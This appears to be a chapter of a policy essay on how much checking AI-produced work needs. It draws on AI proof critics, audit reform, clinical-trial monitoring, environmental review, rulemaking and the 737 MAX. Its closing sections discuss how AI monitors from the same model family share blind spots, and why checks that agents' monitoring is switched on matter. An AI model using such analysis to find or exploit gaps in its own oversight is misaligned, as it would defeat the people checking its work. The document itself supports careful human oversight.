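When most of a model's answers are right, challenging them can add more errors than it removes, even if the model rarely abandons a right answer. Suppose 1% of its answers are wrong, and that when challenged it corrects half of its wrong answers but abandons 10% of its right ones. Challenging 10,000 answers would fix 50 and spoil 990. At that error rate, challenging every answer reduces errors only if the model is more than 99 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to abandon a right one.

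A fresh reviewer can do much better. *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for solving open mathematical problems in which one AI model writes a proof and another criticizes it. The critic normally remembers earlier rounds, but the system replaces it with a fresh one every three rounds, and a proof passes only if a fresh critic accepts it. The process also stops when it runs out of rounds, money or time.

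In the FirstProof challenge, expert referees graded AI solutions to ten research problems and judged six of ProofCouncil's correct, with at most minor revisions. On one of the other problems, a critic that remembered earlier rounds accepted seven versions of the proof. Fresh critics rejected all seven, and the referees later agreed that the proof was incomplete. The critic with memory had presumably come to share the author's assumptions.

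But critics also rejected one proof at every stage, even though the referees judged it correct up to minor revisions. If the critics' approval had been the only way to finish, the system would never have submitted that proof. On another problem, a critic accepted a proof that depended on an unsupported claim. When Schmitt and colleagues showed the same kind of model that proof again, it noticed the weak point but asked only for minor revisions. New evidence helped much more than this second look. The model recognized how serious the gap was after seeing a human solution, and agreed that the central claim was unproven after reading the referees' reports.

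The extra rounds brought ProofCouncil's cost to about \$350 a problem, while a single query to the same underlying model cost about \$12 and solved four problems. The two extra solutions therefore cost about \$1,500 each, which is cheap for an open problem in mathematics but far too much for an ordinary item in the review office. Some mistakes would also have survived any number of rounds. In a separate trial, two of the 21 solutions that mathematicians reviewed answered an easier question than the one asked. The critic couldn't be expected to catch this because it interpreted the problem the same way the author did.

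In *Theorist Toolbox*, Koren (2026) had one model propose results in economic theory while a model from another company tried to refute them. The pair caught three of its own false claims, including one that Koren thinks a single confident attempt would have missed. This was one example, and nobody has verified the mathematics. Still, like ProofCouncil, it supports running another round only if that round brings new evidence, a different method or a reviewer who hasn't seen the earlier discussion.

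### Reopening a closed audit

Closing an audit is easier to justify if the office says in advance what would reopen it. Whenever it dismisses a doubt, it should record its reasons and the assumptions behind them, so that people can tell if one of those assumptions stops being true. The office should reopen an audit when:

- the model, its tools or its permissions change in a way that affects the original reasoning
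- people start using the work for something with higher stakes, as when a summary written for a newsletter ends up guiding drug doses
- somebody brings new evidence for a doubt that the office dismissed or accepted
- a test becomes available for a doubt that nobody could settle before
- minor residual doubts become numerous enough to matter together
- the period that the audit was meant to cover runs out

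Repeating an old objection isn't on the list, however forcefully somebody does it.

Some of these conditions need a numerical threshold. The office audits 45 random unflagged items a week and, at the usual rate, expects to find about one error every 22 weeks. It could reopen its audit of the unflagged items whenever it found three errors within a ten-week period. If the error rate hadn't changed, that would happen in about 1% of such periods. If errors had become ten times as common, it would happen in about 83% of them. If errors had only tripled, the office would usually not notice for several periods. It would need a larger sample if an increase of that size would change its decision.

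An expiry date is especially important for whole models because developers are constantly trying to make them more capable. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues note that a model is more useful when it better understands its own situation, so Google was working to improve an ability that its safety case relied on the model lacking. They recommend stating in a safety case which observed behavior would invalidate it. METR (2026) attached a condition of this kind to its review of Anthropic's risk report on Opus 4.6. Anthropic was still preparing the final public version of the report, and METR promised to update its review if any changes materially affected its opinions.

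## Cutting back checks, and what happened when regulators did

Unlike a single audit, a routine check continues until somebody stops it. Few people want to stop one, because a manager who removes a check may be blamed for the next error, while nobody is blamed for the hours spent on it.

Critics have said that four well-known regimes involve too much checking: US audits of companies' internal controls, the monitoring of clinical trials, US environmental reviews, and court review of new US regulations. All except court review have since been cut back. Researchers have measured the savings in money and time fairly well, but know much less about whether the work got better or worse.

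### Audits of internal controls

After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 404 requires managers of public companies to assess their *internal controls*, the procedures that keep the accounts accurate, such as a second signature on large payments. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also examine the controls. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates these auditors, issued its first rules for these audits, Auditing Standard No. 2 (AS 2), in 2004.

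AS 2 cost more than expected. It required auditors to do a *walkthrough* for every major class of transactions, following a transaction through the company's systems from start to finish. In *Auditing Standard No. 5* (2007), the regulator, the PCAOB, conceded that the effort had sometimes been greater than an effective audit needed. It also suspected that some auditors had met the walkthrough requirement without achieving its purpose, which was to understand where errors could arise.

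The work also drew auditors away from other clients and led to less checking of private companies. According to Chicago Booth Review's *How Sarbanes-Oxley Led to Pricier Audits for Everyone*, nonprofits whose auditors became busy with Section 404 paid 5% more for their audits. Privately held companies cut their use of accountant-certified financial reports by 12% in two years, and gave their banks tax returns or their own figures instead.

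AS 5 replaced AS 2 in 2007. Under the new standard, auditors start from the risks of a serious misstatement and test the controls that address them, paying particular attention to fraud by managers. They can skip a walkthrough if another method achieves the same thing.

Staff at the SEC (2009), the US securities regulator, surveyed companies that had to have their controls audited. After the reform, the average cost of complying with Section 404 fell 19%, from \$2.87 million to \$2.33 million, and the share of audit fees that companies attributed to controls fell by 21%. Compliance also gets cheaper with practice, but that can't explain the whole drop, because companies in their second year of control audits paid less after the reform than second-year companies had paid before it.

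Auditors also seem to have moved their effort to where it was needed. Doogar, Sivadasan and Solomon (2010), in *The Regulation of Public Company Auditing*, found that fees tracked a company's risk of fraud under AS 5 but not under AS 2. Low-risk companies paid less under AS 5 than under AS 2, and high-risk companies paid more. Because fees measure effort, Doogar and colleagues could only infer that auditors had become more effective.

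Studies disagree about whether quality fell. *The Impact of PCAOB Auditing Standard No. 5 on Audit Fees and Audit Quality* reports lower fees and no sign of worse audits. Shepardson and Schroeder (2015), in *Do SOX 404 Control Audits and Management Assessments Improve Overall Internal Control System Quality?*, found that after 2007 controls got worse at companies with control audits, relative to companies without them. They measured controls indirectly, using the accounting estimates in later quarterly reports, which no auditor had examined, on the theory that good controls should improve those estimates. *The Impact of PCAOB Auditing Standard No. 5, the PCAOB Inspection Regime* (2020) points out that AS 5 arrived together with stricter inspections of audit firms and a deep recession, which is a problem for all such comparisons.

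The PCAOB's own inspections are more worrying. Its *Observations from 2010 Inspections of Domestic Annually Inspected Firms* (2012) reports that auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinion on a company's controls in 46 of 309 audits (15%), and in 39 of those 46 they also lacked enough evidence for their opinion on the financial statements. The 15% rose to about 22% in the next year's inspections. The PCAOB listed misuse of the new risk-based approach among the likely causes, along with staff cuts and poor training.

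These figures suggest that when judgment replaces a checklist, people can get the judgment wrong. They don't show that AS 5 made audits worse, because they compare two years under the same standard. The inspectors also tend to choose risky audits, and an opinion without enough evidence may still be correct. An office that replaces a checklist with judgment should spend part of the savings on training its reviewers and inspecting their work.

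The case for keeping control audits in some form is fairly strong. In the SEC's survey, 73% of executives said Section 404 had improved their controls, although most of those who compared its costs and benefits thought the costs were greater. Research reported by CPA Practice Advisor found that the audits can give early warning of fraud.

### Checking clinical trial data against the originals

In a clinical trial, hospital staff copy figures from patients' records into a database. For decades, drug companies sent monitors to the hospitals to check these entries against the records, a practice called *source data verification*. The monitors often checked every entry. The 1996 international guideline allowed companies to check only a sample, but many treated checking everything as the safe choice. American banks similarly came to treat a suggested reporting interval as mandatory.

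In 2014, Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues analyzed 1,168 trials in *Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials* and found that checking trial data against the original records had led to corrections in only 1.1% of entries. They concluded that this checking had little value as the main way to ensure quality, though site visits might still uncover unreported side effects at some hospitals. Several of the researchers worked for drug companies, which pay for the checking, and the analysis was a joint project with Medidata, which sells trial software.

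A low correction rate isn't enough reason to drop a check. The review office's base rate is also about 1%, but each error there costs \$10,000. The better argument against checking trial records this way is that a mistyped digit in one patient's record rarely changes the result of a large trial, while serious problems often leave the original and the copy in agreement. A monitor who compares a blood pressure reading with its copy won't notice that the nurse measured it wrongly or that the patient should never have joined the trial. *Source Data Verification (SDV) Quality in Clinical Research* (2024) adds that monitors make mistakes too.

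In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) endorsed *risk-based monitoring*, which concentrates on the data and procedures that matter most. According to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Analysis finds 100% SDV has minimal impact on overall data quality* (2014), the agency thought this was more likely to protect patients than routinely visiting every site and verifying all the data.

Randomized experiments have since tested that belief, so the evidence here is the best in any of the four fields. In ADAMON, a German study published in 2017, Oana Brosteanu and colleagues assigned hospitals in 11 trials to either extensive or risk-based monitoring. Extensive monitoring took 2.7 times as many hours on site. Independent auditors then examined the records of 1,618 patients from both groups and found at least one major problem for 62% of them, a high rate that was almost the same in each group. The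 results don't rule out that extensive monitoring lowered the rate by up to 8 percentage points.

The best contrary evidence comes from START, a large international HIV trial. Nicole Wyman Engen and colleagues assigned 99 of its sites to yearly visits and 97 to no visits, with central and local monitoring at all of them. The checks found serious problems, mostly with consent forms, for 6.4% of participants at the visited sites and 3.8% at the others, so the visits did find things that other checks missed. The visits cost more than \$2 million and found problems for about 55 extra participants, or at least \$36,000 for each one. The researchers judged that the visits were of limited value to the trial, though they might matter more to a participant who had never properly agreed to take part.

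The two results are compatible. START counted the problems that monitoring found, and people who search harder find more. ADAMON used the same auditors for everyone and counted the problems left at the end, which is closer to what an oversight body wants to know.

Concentrating on risky sites also works only if somebody can identify them. In TEMPER, a British study from 2018, Sally Stenning and colleagues compared visits to sites flagged by warning signs in the central data with visits to similar sites without those signs. Monitors found a major problem at 88% of the flagged sites and 81% of the others. When the researchers excluded one common problem, the failure to renew patients' consent, the figures were 86% and 60%.

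The current international guideline for clinical trials, ICH E6(R3), took effect in the EU in July 2025, and the FDA published it that September. It tells companies to concentrate on what is critical to a trial's quality and lets them combine site visits with remote and central monitoring. Where relevant, companies should also set acceptable ranges in advance and investigate when results fall outside them.

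### Environmental reviews written for the courtroom

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions, such as whether to approve a mine. The largest projects need an environmental impact statement. Statements from 2013–2018 averaged 661 pages, according to the White House's Council on Environmental Quality, and those completed between 2010 and 2018 took an average of 4.5 years. These figures cover few decisions, because agencies exempt the great majority from detailed study.

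Critics say environmental impact statements are so long because agencies write them for judges. Opponents can sue over anything an agency omits, so it includes everything, and the important findings get lost among the trivial ones. The incentive is real, but its size is hard to establish. John Ruple and Kayla Race estimated in 2020 that only about one NEPA decision in 450 ended up in court, though even rare lawsuits can influence how every statement is written. But when Ruple and other colleagues studied 41,000 decisions by the US Forest Service, they attributed many delays to staff shortages, unstable budgets and slow applicants, which would cause delays even if nobody sued.

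Almost nobody has measured whether long environmental impact statements are any good. In the 1980s, Paul Culhane and colleagues compared the forecasts in 29 impact statements with what happened after the projects went ahead. Few forecasts were clearly wrong, but many were too vague to test.

Congress set page limits and deadlines in 2023, and the Supreme Court went further in May 2025. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry oil out of a remote part of Utah. The agency's environmental impact statement ran to more than 3,600 pages, but a lower court rejected it, partly because it didn't fully examine the extra drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed 8–0. *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025) explains that agencies don't have to analyze the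 effects of projects that are separate in time or place or outside their control, and that courts owe agencies substantial deference. Mondaq's *How Much Deference to Agency NEPA Decisions After Seven County* quotes the Court's view that the law's goal is to inform agencies' decisions, "not to paralyze" them.

Lower courts have followed the ruling closely. WilmerHale, a law firm that advises project developers, reviewed dozens of decisions in *One Year After Seven County* (2026) and found that agencies had won more than 80% of the cases. NAEP, an association of environmental professionals, counted 12 agency wins, one of them partial, in 13 published cases. *One Year After Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (O'Connor, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges have also applied the ruling to shorter reviews. *Environmentalists Push Reluctant Courts to Probe Permit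 Reviews* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that only three courts had canceled an agency's decision by March 2026.

Agencies were already winning about 80% of NEPA appeals between 2013 and 2022, according to the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favors faster permitting, so a win rate above 80% is not a large change. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, though, because opponents may now be bringing different cases. A win rate also doesn't show whether projects get built sooner. *Seven County's Legacy Still Unwritten A Year Later* (Goldberg, 2026) reports that the ruling's effect on projects remains untested because businesses have been cautious.

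Early signs about the quality of reviews are mixed. Courts still reject poor ones, and one judge threw out a Forest Service review because its maps and plans were too vague for the public to comment on. But WilmerHale notes that when agencies never explained why they left out a related project, some courts inferred a reason and upheld their reviews. If agencies learn that they needn't give reasons, their reviews will be shorter but harder to check.

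Researchers may never be able to isolate the ruling's effect, because in 2025 the government also withdrew its main NEPA regulations and the Interior Department began reviewing some energy projects in 28 days or less. The department approved a uranium mine in Utah after 11 days. Nobody kept a random set of projects under the old rules for comparison.

### Court review of new regulations

Before a US agency adopts a regulation, it usually has to publish a proposal and consider the public's comments. In the 1970s courts began to take a "hard look" at the resulting rules, demanding detailed explanations and a response to every significant objection. In *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992), the law professor Thomas McGarity argued that this scrutiny and other requirements had made rulemaking slow and rigid, and warned that agencies were turning to methods that gave the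 public less say.

Car safety is the standard example. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst found that the US auto safety agency lost six of its twelve court cases about new safety standards but only one case about a recall. The agency largely stopped writing standards and instead ordered recalls, which deal with a danger only after the cars are on the road. Shapiro and Murphy argue in *Arbitrariness Review Made Reasonable* that court review also makes agencies waste time on "impenetrable explanations".

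*Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) looked for these effects in every regulation that the Interior Department proposed through public comment between 1950 and 1990. It compared the years before 1976 with the years after, when courts and other overseers had supposedly obstructed the process.

| | Before 1976 | From 1976 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposals that became final | 89% | 88% |
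| Final within 200 days | about 80% | about 40% |
| Final within a year | about 90% | about 65% |
| Average length of a Park Service proposal | 1,161 words | 3,206 words |
| Average length of a final Park Service rule | 849 words | 4,014 words |

The department also issued over 50% more regulations a year in the later period. So rulemaking slowed but didn't stall, and fewer than 1% of the regulations took five years or more. Yackee and Yackee suggest that the public gained something from the slower process. In a typical regulation from 1959, the department said only that it had considered "all relevant matters presented". In one from 1986, about signs in a Washington park, it used nearly 6,000 words to answer comments. Longer isn't necessarily better, but readers could at least see the objections and the department's answers.

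*In Search of Slowness* (The Regulatory Review, 2012) describes a similar finding from a study of 150 environmental regulations, in which White House review, another suspected cause of delay, had hardly any connection with how long the regulations took.

The best objection is that counting regulations misses the important ones. An agency might keep issuing routine rules but drop a controversial one before proposing it. Yackee and Yackee acknowledge that they couldn't test for this, and their data also leave out work done before a proposal. Richard Pierce, another law professor, replied in the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* that agencies rarely meet the deadlines Congress sets, and that the delay is serious by that standard. Both sides may be right, since an average over thousands of minor rules can hide a few important failures.

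Courts have never given up "hard look" review, their close scrutiny of agencies' reasoning, so nobody knows what would happen if they did. In 2024 the Supreme Court moved in the opposite direction and told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws.

### Why quality is harder to measure

Fees and days are easy to count, but measuring the quality of decisions requires knowing which ones were right. ADAMON's independent auditors came closest to doing this. For environmental reviews and regulations, researchers mostly have page counts, durations and court results. Courts decide whether an agency followed the law, not whether a mine or regulation was a good idea.

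Both supporters and opponents of cutting a check can easily overclaim. Supporters can point to the savings and say no harm was measured, when nobody has looked for any, while opponents can point to the errors the check catches without asking whether another check would have caught them.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The best-known warning against cutting checks comes from aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let aircraft makers' employees certify parts of their company's designs on its behalf. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing.

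The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor. During development, Boeing gave the software about four times as much control over the tail as originally planned. Key FAA engineers later told government investigators that they had been unfamiliar with the system. In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight, which crashed, killing 189 people. The FAA then estimated that without a fix there might be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. It issued instructions to pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Less than five months after the first crash, a second one, in Ethiopia, killed 157 people.

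Delegation had worked well for decades, and nobody can prove that FAA engineers would have caught the flaw if they had done more of the work themselves. But the FAA's approach differed in important ways from the reforms in accounting and clinical trials.

First, the FAA left much of the checking to Boeing, which had an interest in approval. In a 2016 survey, 39% of the Boeing employees who certified designs on the FAA's behalf reported undue pressure. Auditors could do less under AS 5, but they still came from outside the company. Second, monitors in a clinical trial compare thousands of separate entries, and missing one usually does little harm, whereas a fault in an aircraft's design affects every aircraft built to it. Finally, the software changed after people had judged how dangerous it was, and not everyone who needed to know about the change learned of it.

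### How to remove a check

An office can cut back a check more safely if it finds out what the check contributes and keeps enough of it running to notice if its contribution changes.

Suppose the review office also has someone compare the citations in every item with their sources. This takes six minutes an item and costs \$100,000 a week. The check finds 30 serious errors a week, and catching them is worth \$300,000, but the first check and the deep audits would catch 26 of them anyway. The citation check therefore adds only 4 catches a week, worth \$40,000, which is less than it costs.

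To get the figure of 4, the office has to run its checks separately for a while, so that nobody doing one sees the results of another. Otherwise, whichever check comes first is credited with errors that a later one would also have caught. In four weeks, the office would find about 16 errors that only the citation check catches, which is enough to be fairly sure that the weekly figure is below 10, the number at which the check becomes worth running.

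The office should then stop the check for part of its work, either picking items at random or starting with low-stakes ones. The FAA did something like this in September 2025, when it let Boeing resume issuing final safety certificates for some individual aircraft, a task the FAA had taken over after the crashes. Boeing and the FAA were to issue the certificates in alternate weeks, so the FAA could keep seeing finished aircraft for itself.

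If nothing goes wrong, the office can check citations in a random 10% of items instead of all of them. This saves \$90,000 a week and lets through three or four more errors, which cost about \$36,000. The savings would pay for the 428 extra deep audits that the office lacked the staff to do. Those audits would find 17 errors, so cutting back the citation check could increase the number of errors the office finds.

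The office should decide in advance what would make it restore the check, because by the time the question comes up, it will have spent the savings on something else. It could restore the check if the quarterly sample of 13,000 items turns up ten or more errors that nothing else caught.

| Errors that only this check would find in 10,000 items | Expected in a quarter's sample | Chance of restoring the check |
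| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 (the present rate) | 5 | 4% |
| 10 (the check pays for itself) | 13 | 83% |
| 20 | 26 | over 99% |

The sample also shows whether authors become careless once they know most citations go unchecked, provided they can't tell which ones it includes.

*Efficient Source Data Verification Using Statistical Acceptance Sampling* (2016) describes a similar method for individual batches of clinical research data. A monitor checks a sample from each batch and inspects the rest only if the sample has too many errors. In simulations, this greatly reduced the work and kept the data acceptable. More than half of the remaining checking took place in batches whose samples had too many errors, where it was most likely to be useful.

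A check against rare disasters is an exception, and the office should judge it by planted faults instead of by what it finds.

### Why past results are a weaker guide for AI

The evidence on clinical trials took years to gather, but hospitals still take blood pressure in much the same way as when the research began. AI systems change much faster. Anthropic's Mythos model went through three versions between June and November 2026, so if a sample takes three months to produce results, they may apply to a model that nobody uses anymore.

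The office therefore also needs a faster alarm. At the present rate, fewer than 1% of weekly samples of 1,000 items would contain three or more errors that only the citation check finds. If a new model made such errors ten times as often, the first week's sample would have about a 75% chance of containing three or more. The office could also restore the full check for any new model's work until it has measured that model's error rate.

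Another difference is that many copies of a model can make the same mistake at once. The citation check alone finds about 200 errors a year. Suppose these errors all came from a shared fault that appeared once every ten years and produced 2,000 errors. The yearly average would be the same, but a one-year trial without the check would probably fall in a year without the fault, and the check would look useless.

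The random sample is especially valuable here because it would reveal the shared fault quickly. If the fault produced 500 errors a week, the sample would contain about 50 of them in the first week. The office could then restore the check after losing roughly \$4.5 million, compared with savings of about \$47 million over the ten years. Shared faults are hard to predict but easy to notice once they start, so removing the check could still be sensible if the harm is limited, but not if the first week's errors could kill people, as the 737 MAX's did.

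Checks can also share faults, since an AI overseer from the same model family as the author may overlook the same errors. A human check that found nothing extra when people wrote the work could then be the only independent check left. The office should use its current models and overseers to measure what each check finds that the others miss.

What a check has found in the past can be a poor guide to whether it will be useful in future. A check for invented sources may become pointless as models improve, so even useful checks need a review date. But a check may also have found nothing because models weren't yet capable of the misconduct it is meant to catch. In 2025, for example, a regular check that agents' monitoring was switched on might have found nothing, and an office that dropped it would have missed cases like OpenAI's in October 2026. When a check guards against something that more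 capable models might start doing, it is better to reduce the work it takes, for instance by automating it, than to remove it.
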